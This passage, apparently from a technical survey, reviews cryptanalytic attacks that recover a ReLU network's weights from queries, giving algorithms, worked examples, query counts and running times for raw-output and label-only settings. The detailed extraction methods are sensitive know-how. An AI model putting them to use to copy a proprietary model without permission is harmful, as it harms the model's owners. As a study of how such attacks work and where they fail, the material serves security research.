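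These thresholds work on the networks tested, but they are rules of thumb and can reject a genuine neuron. In the small example, suppose only the first layer-2 neuron is active. The layer-3 neuron then gives the weights (1, 3), the correct signature of that layer-2 neuron. Its group now contains matches from a deeper layer, so it looks suspicious. Liu and colleagues found two such neurons and added a further check to keep them.

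### Combining incomplete solutions

The other fault is the loss of rank, which leaves many solutions for the weights consistent with the measurements at one critical point. The 2020 method picks one of these solutions arbitrarily, so its attempt to match it with solutions from other points fails. Liu and colleagues keep the whole set of solutions from each point and look for weights shared by two sets.

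Suppose a neuron's true weights are (1, 2, 3, 4), up to a common factor. At one critical point, the attacker can determine only the sum of the first two weights, along with the third and fourth. At another, the first two are clear but only the sum of the last two is known, and everything is scaled by 2. The solutions are

$$(t,\ 3-t,\ 3,\ 4)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2,\ 4,\ u,\ 14-u),$$

where $t$ and $u$ can be any numbers. If both points belong to the same neuron, some factor $\lambda$ makes the two lists equal:

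$$t=2\lambda,\qquad 3-t=4\lambda,\qquad 3=\lambda u,\qquad 4=\lambda(14-u).$$

The first three equations give $\lambda=\tfrac12$, $t=1$ and $u=6$. The fourth then becomes 4 = ½ × 8, which is true, so the attacker accepts the match and has all four weights. If the second list had ended in $15-u$, the fourth equation would have given 4 = 4.5, and the attacker would have rejected the match.

In general, if the two solution sets have $k$ and $r$ free directions, there are $1+k+r$ unknowns, including the factor $\lambda$. The attacker accepts a match only when more than $1+k+r$ preceding neurons are active at both points, which leaves at least one equation as a check.

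This change made at least 90% of the critical points in layer 4 of the digit network usable, up from 6%. To get the same number of usable points, the attacker collects 15 times fewer points and compares about 225 times fewer pairs. All seven neurons in that layer that ever switch on then appeared as correct groups, and the filters removed the remaining false groups.

Comparing pairs takes polynomial time. A set of 3,000 points has about 4.5 million pairs, each with its own system of equations. Intersecting three sets at a time would make more points usable, but there are about 4.5 billion triples, and Liu and colleagues used only pairs.

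Pairs of critical points may not be enough in a wide network. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, of which 100 are active at each of two critical points, and the attacker has 68 degrees of freedom. Each solution set then has 32 free directions, so the points must share more than 65 active neurons. Two independent random choices of 100 neurons out of 256 share about 39. The attacker would have to find points with unusually similar activity or combine more than two points. Following one neuron's boundary from point to point could supply such points but would take more queries.

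The method fails on very deep, narrow networks. In a 784-8^(16)-1 network, Liu and colleagues recovered nothing in the last four hidden layers, where the attacker almost always had one degree of freedom. A point with $s$ active neurons then has $s-1$ free directions, and two such points can never share enough active neurons to satisfy the rule. They expect wider networks to keep more rank, but they did not test the full method on a wider network of that depth.

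### Keeping errors small enough to continue

In the 2025 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues attacked each layer separately, using perfect copies of the earlier layers. When they used their own recovered layers instead, rounding errors stopped the attack at layer 5 of the 784-8^(8)-1 network and at layer 3 of the other two networks. The February 2026 version includes several changes that improve precision.

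One change Liu and colleagues made was to normalize the unknown factor attached to each signature. These factors are harmless in exact arithmetic, because the next layer's weights absorb them. In practice they can differ so much that the next layer's equations mix very large and very small numbers. In layer 2 of the 784-8^(8)-1 network, the non-zero factors ranged from 0.56 to 161.71, a ratio of 289. For one neuron in the following layer, the recovered weight ratios were wrong by up to about 5%, far too much for reliable matching. After normalization, the same ratios were correct to two decimal places.

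### When some signs remain uncertain

An attacker who searches over the $k$ signs that the wiggle leaves undecided has $2^k$ combinations to try. If $k$ is a fixed share $\alpha$ of the layer's $d$ neurons, the number is

$$2^{\alpha d},$$

which is still exponential in width. A small share only delays the growth, as the table shows for one uncertain neuron in 25.

| Width of the layer | Uncertain signs | Combinations |
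|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 2,560 | 102 | 5 × 10³⁰ |

The search stays polynomial only if the number of uncertain signs, $k$, grows no faster than the logarithm of the width, $d$. With $k=2\log_2 d$, for example, there are $d^2$ combinations. Foerster and colleagues suggested, but did not implement, testing the combinations in parallel, which would shorten the running time without reducing the total work. The networks they examined had at most ten neurons with uncertain signs per case, so their results do not show how $k$ grows with width.

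Liu and colleagues avoid the enumeration by using the signs that the wiggle confidently recovers to shrink the system of equations for output coefficients. The smaller system has a unique solution only if it has as many independent equations as unknowns. In a layer of 256 neurons with a tenth of the signs in doubt, 230 signs are confident, and about half of those neurons are inactive at a typical input. Setting their 115 coefficients to zero leaves 141 unknowns, but an attacker with 68 degrees of freedom gets only 68 independent equations near one input.

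Equations from neighbouring regions can make up the difference, but the combined rank is at most the sum of the separate ranks. Two regions give at most 136 independent equations, so the attacker needs at least three regions, and more if their equations overlap.

Solving the combined system takes polynomial time no matter how many signs are uncertain. But the method needs suitable regions, and Liu and colleagues do not prove that every network has them or that an attacker can find them with polynomially many queries. The method also relies on the signs assigned with high confidence being correct. If one is wrong, the attacker can end up setting an active neuron's coefficient to zero. Extra equations would usually reveal the contradiction, but not which neuron caused it.

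### Running the attack from start to finish

With these changes, Liu and colleagues ran the full attack on three networks, using an ordinary desktop processor and 3,000 critical points for each layer after the first. At every layer, the attack relied on what it had already recovered. In the table, covered inputs are those for which no missing weight or neuron affects the calculation. The figures for the width-16 network include its unfinished seventh layer.

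| | 3072-8^(8)-10, colour photographs | 784-8^(8)-1, digits | 784-16^(8)-1, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers the attack got through | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Time for signatures | 19 h 18 min | 1 h 43 min | 7 h 44 min |
| Time for signs | 13 min | 4 min | more than 36 min |
| Queries for signatures | 718 million | 182 million | 237 million |
| Queries for signs | 215 million | 114 million | 355 million |
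| Share of inputs covered | 73% | 75% | attack incomplete |
| Relative error on covered inputs | 0.04% | 0.003% | attack incomplete |

Recovering signatures took 96% of the time on the smaller completed network and 99% on the larger, which confirms the bottleneck that Foerster and colleagues had found. The sign step used a larger share of the queries than of the time: 23% on the photograph network, 39% on the width-8 digit network and more than half on the third network.

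The attack on the width-16 network stopped at layer 7, where it found signatures for only 12 of the 16 neurons, with too little precision to recover their signs. When Liu and colleagues supplied perfect earlier layers, the same method recovered about 94% of the weights that matter in layer 8, so accumulated error explains much of the failure.

The two completed attacks also fall short of the standard that Carlini and colleagues set in 2020, which allowed the copy to exceed the stated error on only one input in a billion. The copies from these two attacks may exceed it on about a quarter of inputs. The test inputs are random points with coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, so these shares do not measure how the copies behave on real photographs or digits.

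The attack looks more successful when measured by the proportion of weights recovered. For the photograph network this is 99.9%, but 24,576 of the network's 25,104 weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. Yet one missing weight in layer 4, attached to a neuron that is almost always on, affects 23% of inputs and accounts for most of the lost coverage.

More queries would close some of the gaps, but not all. If all of a neuron's critical points lie where a preceding neuron is inactive, the weight between the two does not affect the measurements. It may still affect the output where both neurons are active. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable.

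They tested the difference by doubling the number of critical points to 6,000 per layer, again with perfect earlier layers. On the width-16 digit network, which had no unreachable weights, coverage rose from 71% to 80%. On the width-8 digit network, all eight unreachable weights remained, and coverage rose only from 74.1% to 74.8%. Unreachable weights should be rarer in networks with more inputs, because two boundaries are less likely to miss each other.

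### Two claims to polynomial time

In the abstract of their 2026 version, Liu and colleagues claim "the very first end-to-end model extraction method that runs in polynomial time". Canales-Martínez and colleagues had announced polynomial-time extraction in a paper title more than two years earlier, but the two claims differ in scope.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues regarded the 2020 signature step as already polynomial and the sign search as the only obstacle, so they considered the whole attack polynomial once they had replaced that search. Liu and colleagues call the resulting claim of extraction only partly true, because the signature step it depends on had never worked beyond the third layer in a comparable network. They mention one exception, a fourth layer that Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported recovering, but that layer was strongly contractive and so avoided the two faults.

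Liu and colleagues call their attack "end-to-end" because it recovers both signatures and signs and uses its own results from earlier layers to recover each new one. They call it "polynomial" because no step searches through exponentially many combinations. Their claim to be first is fair in this sense, since the 2020 attack ran from start to finish but used an exponential search where the layers were not contractive. However, they do not give an overall bound on time or queries in terms of width and depth, or prove that the attack succeeds with high probability. Their claim that "at least eight layers" can be extracted consistently holds for all three networks when each layer is attacked separately, but the full attack completed eight layers only at width 8.

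Foerster and colleagues make a third claim on their poster, that extraction takes polynomial time for networks with around four hidden layers and fewer than 256 neurons per layer. This claim is about which networks are practical to attack. Polynomial time describes how running time grows as networks get larger, so the term doesn't apply to a range of sizes with a fixed upper limit.

The measured times don't show whether running time grows polynomially or exponentially with width. Signature recovery by Liu and colleagues, given perfect earlier layers, took 2 hours 6 minutes on the digit network of width 8 and 11 hours 17 minutes at width 16, or 5.4 times as long. A power law fitted to these two points grows as about $d^{2.4}$ and gives roughly a year at width 256, while an exponential fit gives about $10^{19}$ years. The argument for polynomial growth relies on counting the operations in each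 step and on assuming that the number of critical points needed grows only polynomially.

Liu and colleagues began to test signature recovery at width 256, on layer 4 of a 784-256^(16)-1 network. They collected 100,000 critical points, of which only 12% belonged to that layer. False signatures from deeper layers combine many weights along many paths, so their entries tend to vary more than those of genuine signatures. Discarding the most variable signatures raised the share of layer-4 points to 26%. This should make the later comparison of pairs, which would involve about five billion pairs without the filtering, at least five times as fast. They ran into hardware limits before they had enough matching signatures to measure the speed-up.

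## Attacks that see only the predicted class

When the oracle returns only a label, such as "dog" or "car", the attacker cannot measure the changes in slope that raw-output attacks rely on. The label is usually the same on both sides of a critical point, where a neuron's value is zero. It changes only where two classes tie for the highest score, and these points are usually not critical points. With two classes, each query gives at most one bit, whereas a raw output is a 64-bit number.

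Carlini, Chávez-Saab, Hambitzer, Rodríguez-Henríquez and Shamir reduced sign recovery from exponential to polynomial time in this setting too, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (EUROCRYPT 2025). All of them except Carlini had also worked on polynomial-time sign recovery from raw outputs. Carlini et al. trace the label-only problem back to Baum, who in 1991 gave a method for learning a network from chosen inputs and their labels, with a proof for networks of up to four neurons.

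### Bends in the decision boundary

The inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score form the decision boundary. Inside one linear region both scores are linear, so the boundary between them is flat. Where the boundary enters a neighbouring region, one neuron switches, the slopes of the scores change, and the boundary usually bends. An attacker can follow the boundary and detect this bend using only labels. The input at the bend, which Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues call a dual point, is both on the decision boundary and a critical point of some neuron.

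Suppose a network has two inputs, and the score for "dog" minus the score for "car" is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-2.$$

The decision boundary is the same bent line as in the small example of the 2020 attack, with a sloping piece between (0, 1) and (2, 0). The first neuron switches at (0, 1) and the second at (2, 0), so these are dual points. The first neuron also switches at (0, 5), but the label is "dog" on both sides, so the attacker sees no change.

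An attacker who sees only labels therefore misses some neurons that raw outputs would reveal. A neuron has no dual points if its boundary never meets the decision boundary. A neuron that adds equal amounts to both tied scores does not bend the decision boundary between those two classes, although it may bend the boundary between another pair. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues accept that their attack cannot find the weights of a neuron that does not affect the shape of the decision boundary, but they expect such neurons to be rare in normally trained networks.

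### The exponential attack of 2024

Yi Chen and colleagues published the first of the recent label-only attacks, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, at ASIACRYPT 2024. The attack also uses points on the decision boundary to find signatures. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, it handles only two classes, and its signature step is polynomial only for some architectures with very few hidden layers.

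The attack by Yi Chen and colleagues needs only polynomially many queries, but it takes exponential time because they had no efficient way to test the neurons' signs. Like the general attack of 2020, it tries all $2^d$ sign combinations in a layer of $d$ neurons.

Their experiments stopped at four neurons in two hidden layers. In a 1024-2-2-1 network, each hidden layer has only four combinations of signs, so the search is trivial. (The 2025 paper lists this network with 2,508 parameters, but the weights and biases add up to 2,059.)

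### Finding a dual point

The 2025 attack finds dual points as follows:

1. Choose two random inputs with different labels. Repeatedly halve the line between them to find a point on the decision boundary.
2. Step away from this point in a random direction and search for the boundary again, which gives a second point near the first.
3. Extend the line through the two points. It stays on the boundary as long as the boundary is flat. The place where it leaves the boundary is the dual point.
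4. Search for the boundary just beyond the bend, to get a point on either side of it.
5. At both of these points, measure the boundary's normal, which is the direction perpendicular to it.

To measure a normal, the attacker takes a small step along one coordinate, then searches along another until it returns to the boundary. On the sloping piece of the example, $x+2y=2$, a step of 0.02 in $x$ requires a step of −0.01 in $y$, so the entries of the normal are in the ratio 1 to 2. The attacker repeats this for every coordinate.

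Each search takes about one query per binary digit of precision. With 784 inputs and 50 binary digits, a normal takes about 39,000 queries and a dual point about 78,000. An attacker who sees raw outputs can measure the slopes on both sides of a critical point with about 1,600 queries. Seeing only labels raises the number of queries about 50-fold, a polynomial increase.

### Signatures from two dual points

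When a neuron switches on, the normal of the decision boundary changes by a multiple of that neuron's weights. Labels give the directions of the normals before and after the change but not their lengths, so the attacker cannot subtract one from the other to get the signature, as with raw outputs. But the weights are a combination of the two normals, so they lie in the plane that the normals span. A second dual point of the same neuron gives a second plane, and the two planes usually intersect only in the line of the weights.

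Take a first-layer neuron with incoming weights (1, 1, 2) and bias −4. The table shows two of its dual points.

| Dual point | Normal on the inactive side | Normal on the active side | Direction perpendicular to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 2) | (0, −2, 1) |
| (0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, 0, −1) |

The directions in the last column run along the neuron's boundary, so they are perpendicular to its weights. The vector (1, 1, 2) is the only one perpendicular to both directions, up to a scale factor, so it is the signature. The neuron's value is zero at (4, 0, 0), which gives a bias of −4.

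The attacker also has to check that the points belong to the same neuron. The step from one point to the other, (−4, 0, 2), is perpendicular to (1, 1, 2), so both points lie on the same plane with normal (1, 1, 2). If the second point had been (0, 0, 3), the step would have been (−4, 0, 3), which is not perpendicular to (1, 1, 2), and the match would have failed.

With $d_0$ inputs, the directions perpendicular to both normals form a space of $d_0-2$ dimensions, which Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues call the dual space. Two dual spaces from the same first-layer neuron have only one direction perpendicular to both, which is the neuron's signature. Dual spaces from different neurons generally span the whole input space.

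For deeper layers, the attacker discards the dual points of known neurons and uses the recovered layers to map the remaining dual spaces to the target layer's input. Preceding neurons that are inactive at both points contribute nothing there, so the attacker compares the number of directions covered with the number of preceding neurons active at one or both points. As with raw outputs, inactive neurons leave gaps in the signatures, which the attacker fills in using more dual points.

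### Sorting the points by neuron

The attacker does not know in advance which dual points belong together, and the 2025 attack compares them in pairs. This step is called clustering. For $n$ dual points there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. Each comparison calculates the rank of a matrix with about $2d$ rows of length $d$, where $d$ is the number of values entering the layer, and this takes on the order of $d^3$ steps. The total cost is on the order of

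$$n^2d^3.$$

Rounding errors sometimes produce a match between unrelated points. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues put the chance at around one in a million per pair. A million dual points make about 500 billion pairs, and so about 500,000 false matches. The attacker therefore looks for groups in which every point matches every other, since an unrelated point rarely matches a whole group.

Deep layers can realistically require a million dual points. In the test network, the first layer needed a few thousand, but later layers could need millions because some of the preceding neurons were almost always off.

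### Using distance in place of slope to find signs

The neuron wiggle finds a neuron's sign by comparing how much the output changes on each side of a critical point. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure these changes, so Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues instead measure how far the attacker can walk along the decision boundary before it bends. The attacker starts at a dual point and walks in the direction that changes the target neuron's value most, first to one side and then to the other, stopping each time a neuron in a later layer switches and bends the boundary.

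On the active side, the change in the target neuron's value reaches the later layers, so neurons there tend to change faster and switch sooner. For example, a later neuron at −0.6 reaches zero after 0.5 units of distance if it rises by 1.2 per unit on the active side, and after 0.6 units if it rises by 1.0 per unit on the inactive side. The attacker counts the side with the shorter walk as one vote for the active side, then repeats the test at other dual points.

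The attacker can use the recovered weights to tell whether a bend comes from an earlier layer or the target layer. Neither kind of bend helps determine the sign, so the attacker either measures a new normal and keeps walking or discards the dual point. No neurons follow the last hidden layer, so for that layer the attacker instead measures how far one can walk before a third class overtakes the two tied classes.

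The number of votes needed depends on how often each vote is right. For 99% confidence, about 10 votes are enough if they all agree, about 100 if 65% of them favour one side, and about 1,000 if 55% do. This number grows as $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the margin above one half. Sign recovery is therefore polynomial as long as $\delta$ does not shrink too quickly as the network grows. The neuron wiggle depends on the same condition, which is unproved.

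### What the CIFAR-10 experiment included

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues tested their methods on a 3072-256^(3)-64-10 network, which has 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 weights and biases. It labels 52% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The third column below shows how often later neurons changed faster on the target neuron's active side, which the researchers checked by looking inside the network.

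| Hidden layer | Neurons | Later neurons faster on the active side | Worst neuron | Average dual points per neuron | Time for signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 100% | 100% | 100 | 15 min |
| 2 | 256 | 96% | 64% | 1,142 | 2.5 h |
| 3 | 256 | 82% | 59% | 1,275 | 5 h |
| 4 | 64 | 100% | 100% | 876 | 40 min |

The attack recovered all 832 signs in about 8.5 hours on a 256-core computer. Six neurons in layer 2 and seven in layer 3 had a confidence of 75% or less after the first run, so the attack tested them again with new points. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a similar machine with a graphics processor, and most were accurate to 18 or more bits.

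These times cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. Each layer's recovery started from perfect copies of the earlier layers. To recover the signatures, the program calculated normals from the network's own weights, which a real attacker does not have. To recover the signs, it was given the dual points and normals. The 16 hours also exclude clustering, which Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues expected to take weeks for a million points. The experiment shows that the separate calculations give correct weights and signs when their inputs are correct, but nobody extracted this network from labels alone.

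### A polynomial cost of 94 years

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, measured how much time the missing step would take. They ran the original comparison on 200 dual points from the same kind of CIFAR-10 network. For the first layer, 18,476 comparisons took 42,372 seconds, or about 2.3 seconds each. They then counted how many comparisons a set of 100,000 points would require:

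$$1{,}296{,}384{,}990\times2.29\text{ seconds}\approx3\times10^{9}\text{ seconds}\approx825{,}800\text{ hours}.$$

This is about 94 years for one layer. If each comparison used only one processor core, 256 cores would still need more than four months.

The formula $n^2d^3$ is polynomial, but with $n=100{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$ it gives about $3\times10^{20}$ steps. That is far fewer than $2^{256}$, but still far too many for an ordinary computer. Ten times as many points would require a hundred times as many steps. However, a better algorithm can reduce a large polynomial number of steps to a practical one.

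### Comparing four vectors instead of thousands

Chen, Tang and colleagues found two such algorithms. The first, the Normal Rank Check, tests the four normals directly. This works because two dual spaces leave a direction uncovered exactly when the two planes of normals share a direction. If the points belong to the same neuron, the four normals span at most three dimensions, and otherwise they generally span four. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, this replaces a matrix of more than 6,000 rows with one of four rows.

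In deeper layers, the attacker first has to translate each normal to the input of the target layer. This takes about $d^3$ steps per point, but only once. Each comparison then takes on the order of $d$ steps, so the worst-case total falls from $n^2d^3$ to

$$nd^3+n^2d.$$

For 100,000 points and $d=3{,}072$, the total drops by a factor of about 100,000.

The second algorithm is faster still but only approximates the signature, by removing from one normal the part that points along the other. In the three-input example, the first dual point gives the direction (0, 1, 2) and the second gives (1, 0, 2), each 24 degrees away from the true (1, 1, 2). The approximation is much better in many dimensions, where two random directions are almost perpendicular and the subtraction removes little of the signature. The attacker can then compare two points by the angle between their approximate signatures.

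For random weights, Chen, Tang and colleagues prove that the average error, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle, is at most $1/d$. The error was larger in trained networks: about 0.008 in the CIFAR-10 network, where $1/d = 1/256 \approx 0.004$, and about 0.06 in a network of 64-neuron layers, where $1/d = 1/64 \approx 0.016$. Their abstract of June 2026 justifies the method by saying that trained neurons tend to learn distinct features, but Foerster and colleagues found neurons in the same layer with very similar weights. Chen, Tang and colleagues used the rank check in the middle layers of the narrower network.

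The table compares running times for recovering signatures. Except for the first row, the times for the original method are estimates.

| Network | Layer | Original clustering | New clustering | Signatures recovered by the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-64^(4)-10 | 1 | 55 minutes | 3 minutes | all 64 |
| 64-64^(4)-10 | 2 | 1,479 hours | 4.2 hours | all 64 |
| 64-64^(4)-10 | 3 | 1,080 hours | 6.6 hours | 26 of 64 |
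| 3072-256^(3)-64-10 | 1 | 825,846 hours | 6.4 hours | all 256 |
| 3072-256^(3)-64-10 | 2 | 93,568 hours | 4.2 hours | 238 of 256 |

On the smaller network, which classifies handwritten digits, Chen, Tang and colleagues found the dual points, clustered them and calculated the signatures using labels alone. On the larger one, they still calculated the normals from the network's weights. A perfect clustering of the same 100,000 points would also have given 238 signatures in layer 2, so recovering the signatures of the other 18 neurons would require more points. They did not recover the signs in any of these runs. The paper also adapts the approximate signatures to small convolutional networks.

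The paper gives an average complexity of only $nd^3$, which assumes that every point belongs to a neuron in the target layer. For 100,000 points and 256 neurons, this predicts about 13 million comparisons. The paper's count for the first layer of its CIFAR-10 network is about a hundred times higher, probably because points from deeper layers match nothing and stay in the pool. The worst-case formula is therefore the better guide, and the saving comes from doing less computation per comparison.

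The new tests also become less accurate in deep layers. The rank check found nearly every true match in the first two layers of the CIFAR-10 network but only 89% in the fourth, where 14% of the points had lost rank in earlier layers. Approximate signatures need at least ten preceding neurons that are active at both points. With fewer, only 20% of the matches reported in layer 3 were correct. In layer 4, Chen, Tang and colleagues needed about 1.2 times as many dual points as the original method to make up for missed matches.

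### Signs from normals the attacker already has

The boundary walk, like clustering, was an obstacle to a complete attack. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo explain why the walk is hard with labels alone. A small error in a normal makes the walk drift off the boundary, and the drift looks like a bend. Long steps can skip over a real bend, while short steps use many queries. The attacker also has to measure a new normal every time the walk crosses the boundary of a known neuron. If this happened once per vote for 256 neurons with 1,000 votes each, and each normal took 3,071 searches of 50 queries, the attack would need about 39 billion extra queries for one layer.

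Canales-Martínez and Santos took an algebraic approach in their work on extracting some of a network's layers. According to Chen, Tang and colleagues, the method Canales-Martínez presented at LATINCRYPT 2025 applies the system of equations for signs in the label-only setting.

The cosine method of Ito, Miura and Todo needs no new queries. It reuses the normals from signature recovery and relies on the relation

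$$v_{\text{on}}=v_{\text{off}}+\beta\,\Gamma^{\top}w.$$

Here $v_{\text{on}}$ and $v_{\text{off}}$ are the normals on the active and inactive sides, $w$ is the target neuron's weight vector, $\Gamma^{\top}$ maps $w$ to a direction in the network's input space, and $\beta$ is an unknown number. Only the active side's normal contains the target's weights, so it tends to lie closer to the line of the signature.

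At both dual points of the three-input example, the inactive side's normal has a cosine similarity of 0.41 with (1, 1, 2) and the active side's normal has 0.95, so both points give the right sign. The attacker compares squared cosines because $\beta$ can be negative and the signature's sign is unknown.

In deeper layers, the comparison needs two corrections. The recovered layers stretch some directions more than others, so the attacker maps the normals to the input of the target layer. In trained networks, many neurons' weights also point in similar directions, which can bring the inactive side's normal close to the signature by chance, so the attacker rescales the space to give those directions less weight.

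Ito, Miura and Todo estimate the number of dual points needed by treating the two cosines as random numbers with mean zero. If half of the neurons are active, the cosine's variance in a layer of width $d$ is about $2/d$ on the inactive side and $6/d$ on the active side. The difference in squared cosines then averages $4/d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{80}/d$ at each point. With $N$ points, the average difference divided by its standard error is

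$$\sqrt N\times\frac{4}{\sqrt{80}},$$

which reaches 3 at $N=45$. The width cancels out, so under these assumptions a wider layer does not need more points per neuron.

They tested both methods on a digit-recognition network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. They used 50 dual points per neuron and exact values for everything already recovered.

| Hidden layer | Neurons tested | Right signs, cosine method | Right signs, boundary walk |
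|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 105 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 85 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 80 |
| 5 | 126 | 123 | 67 |

In layer 5, the boundary walk was right for 53% of the neurons, hardly better than guessing. The method normally uses 100 to 1,000 points per neuron, so 50 are too few.

A further test corrected the cosine method's four errors. The inactive side's normal is a combination of the weights of the other active neurons. Once the attacker has excluded enough neurons it is confident are inactive, the remaining signatures no longer span every direction it can observe. The inactive side's normal still lies in their span, but the active side's generally does not, so a single dual point can be enough to determine the sign.

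### End-to-end attacks from labels

A later version of the EUROCRYPT 2025 paper includes an attack that uses only labels throughout. According to Ito, Miura and Todo, the attacked network is artificial, with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. The weight vectors in each hidden layer are perpendicular to each other, and the biases make each neuron active about half the time. Trained networks do not have this structure, which makes it much easier to find dual points where all the preceding neurons are active. At such a point, walking on the target neuron's inactive side cannot switch a later neuron before an earlier one switches, so the distance test becomes nearly certain.

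Ito, Miura and Todo then attacked four trained networks, two for handwritten digits and two for pictures of clothing. Besides the signs, they had to deal with wrong and incomplete signatures. A group of matching points may come from a neuron in a deeper layer, as it can with raw outputs. They tested each such group by predicting where else the supposed neuron should bend the decision boundary and checking for a bend there. In a second error, specific to labels, the attacker mistakes a flat piece of the decision boundary for a neuron. To avoid this, they rejected a candidate if it was nearly parallel to a measured normal at almost every point in its group. To fill in missing weights, they searched for dual points at which the relevant preceding neuron is active, or worked the weights out from neurons in the next layer.

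| Network | Dual points collected | Queries | Time for signatures | Agreement of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-16^(4)-10, digits | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 25 seconds | 98.5% |
| 784-16^(4)-10, clothing | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 2.5 minutes | 100% |
| 784-16^(6)-10, digits | 400,000 | 106 billion | 66 minutes | 99.9% |
| 784-16^(6)-10, clothing | 400,000 | 106 billion | 47 minutes | 99.7% |

The attack missed only the hidden neurons that were active on at most 1% of random inputs, three in the deeper digit network and one in the deeper clothing network. The agreement figures come from 100,000 random inputs for each network, so they do not show how the copies behave on real pictures. The attack recovered all 64 hidden neurons in the shallower digit network, so numerical errors probably explain why the copy's labels differ from the original's on 1.5% of inputs.

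The times in the table leave out the collection of dual points, which accounts for almost all the queries. Each point took about 265,000 queries, more than three times the estimate of 78,000 for 50-digit searches. An oracle that answered 1,000 queries per second would need about two months for each of the shallower networks and more than three years for each of the deeper ones. Liu and colleagues used about 600 million queries to attack six layers of the same width using raw outputs, so the label-only attack on six layers took roughly 180 times as many.

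Ito, Miura and Todo collected 20 times as many dual points for six hidden layers as for four. They chose these numbers in advance, so the increase does not measure how many points an attacker needs at each depth. In their earlier paper, they argued that the number of points needed can grow exponentially with depth.

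## The case that cost can grow exponentially with depth

The label-only attack of 2025 takes polynomial time only if the attacker can find dual points for every neuron with polynomially many queries. Ito and colleagues (CRYPTO 2026) argue that this condition fails in deep networks because some neurons switch so rarely that finding their dual points would take a number of queries exponential in depth. The attacker cannot safely leave those neurons out.

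### Neurons that hardly ever switch

Ito and colleagues call a neuron "persistent" if it is active on all but a small share of random inputs, and "dead" if it is inactive on all but a small share. Both definitions depend on how the attacker draws the inputs, so a neuron can be persistent under one input distribution and switch on and off often under another.

The attack starts each search from two random inputs with different labels, and it needs at least two dual points per neuron. If a neuron is active on a share $p$ of inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 0.5 for a neuron active on half of inputs and about 0.002 for one inactive on one input in a thousand. Ito and colleagues explored a million dual points and compared each neuron's share of them with this probability. In their trained networks, the two were strongly correlated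 in every layer and closely proportional in layer 10.

A neuron that is almost always on therefore yields almost no dual points. The attacker also gets no sign that the neuron exists, because labels reveal a neuron only where it bends the decision boundary.

### How fast switches become rarer

The evidence for exponential growth is experimental rather than theoretical. Ito and colleagues trained ten 20-layer networks (counting the output layer) with 256 neurons in each hidden layer. Five learned to recognise handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 94.7%, and five learned to recognise pictures of clothing, with an average accuracy of 84.8%. They measured the share of random inputs on which each neuron was active and the share on which it was inactive, then recorded the lowest value of each share in every layer. They report that these minimum shares fall exponentially from layer to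 layer.

As a simplified example, suppose the most persistently active neuron in layer $\ell$ is inactive on a share $r^\ell$ of random inputs, where $r$ is a constant below one. The attacker then needs $1/r^\ell$ random inputs on average to find one that makes it inactive, and this number grows exponentially with depth.

| Layer | Average number of inputs if the share halves at each layer | If it falls to a quarter at each layer |
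|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

This calculation does not include width. In practice, a search may find a dual point belonging to any of thousands of other neurons, which raises the number of searches needed, but only by a factor of about the number of neurons. In the later end-to-end attack, finding a dual point took about 265,000 queries. At that rate, a million searches would take 2.65 × 10¹¹ queries, or about 8.4 years at 1,000 queries per second.

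One plausible cause of the fall is that different inputs produce more similar values in deeper layers. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo note that even random inputs may produce only a limited set of activation patterns there. Suppose a neuron's value before the ReLU follows a bell curve over random inputs. If its mean is two standard deviations above zero, the neuron is off on 2.3% of inputs. At four standard deviations the share is 0.003%, and at six it is one in a billion. The curve therefore only has to narrow moderately at each layer for switches to become exponentially rare.

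The measurements cover one width, one total depth and one way of choosing inputs. Ito and colleagues also tested an untrained network for comparison, using a billion inputs. That is too few to measure a share far below one in a billion, so the rate of decline beyond that point is unknown.

An attacker also doesn't have to choose inputs at random. Using larger inputs doesn't help if all the network's biases are zero, because multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change any neuron's state. But an attacker who knows the earlier layers could search for inputs that produce unusual values in the next one, though no search can find the boundary of a neuron that stays on for every input. The experiments don't test this approach, so they show how many queries one kind of search needs, but don't prove that every attack needs exponentially many.

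### Why the attacker cannot leave the neuron out

An attacker who has missed a neuron has to calculate the next layer's inputs as if that neuron's output were zero. This rarely causes errors if the neuron is almost always off, but it nearly always does if the neuron is almost always on.

Suppose the recovered layers output two numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Both come from ReLUs, so neither can be negative. The layer under attack has three neurons:

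$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1-2),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2-2),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1+u_2+5).$$

Neuron $C$ is always on, because $u_1+u_2+5$ is at least 5. The attacker finds $A$ and $B$ but misses $C$. A neuron in the following layer has the value

$$2A+3B+C-16\;=\;2A+3B+u_1+u_2-11.$$

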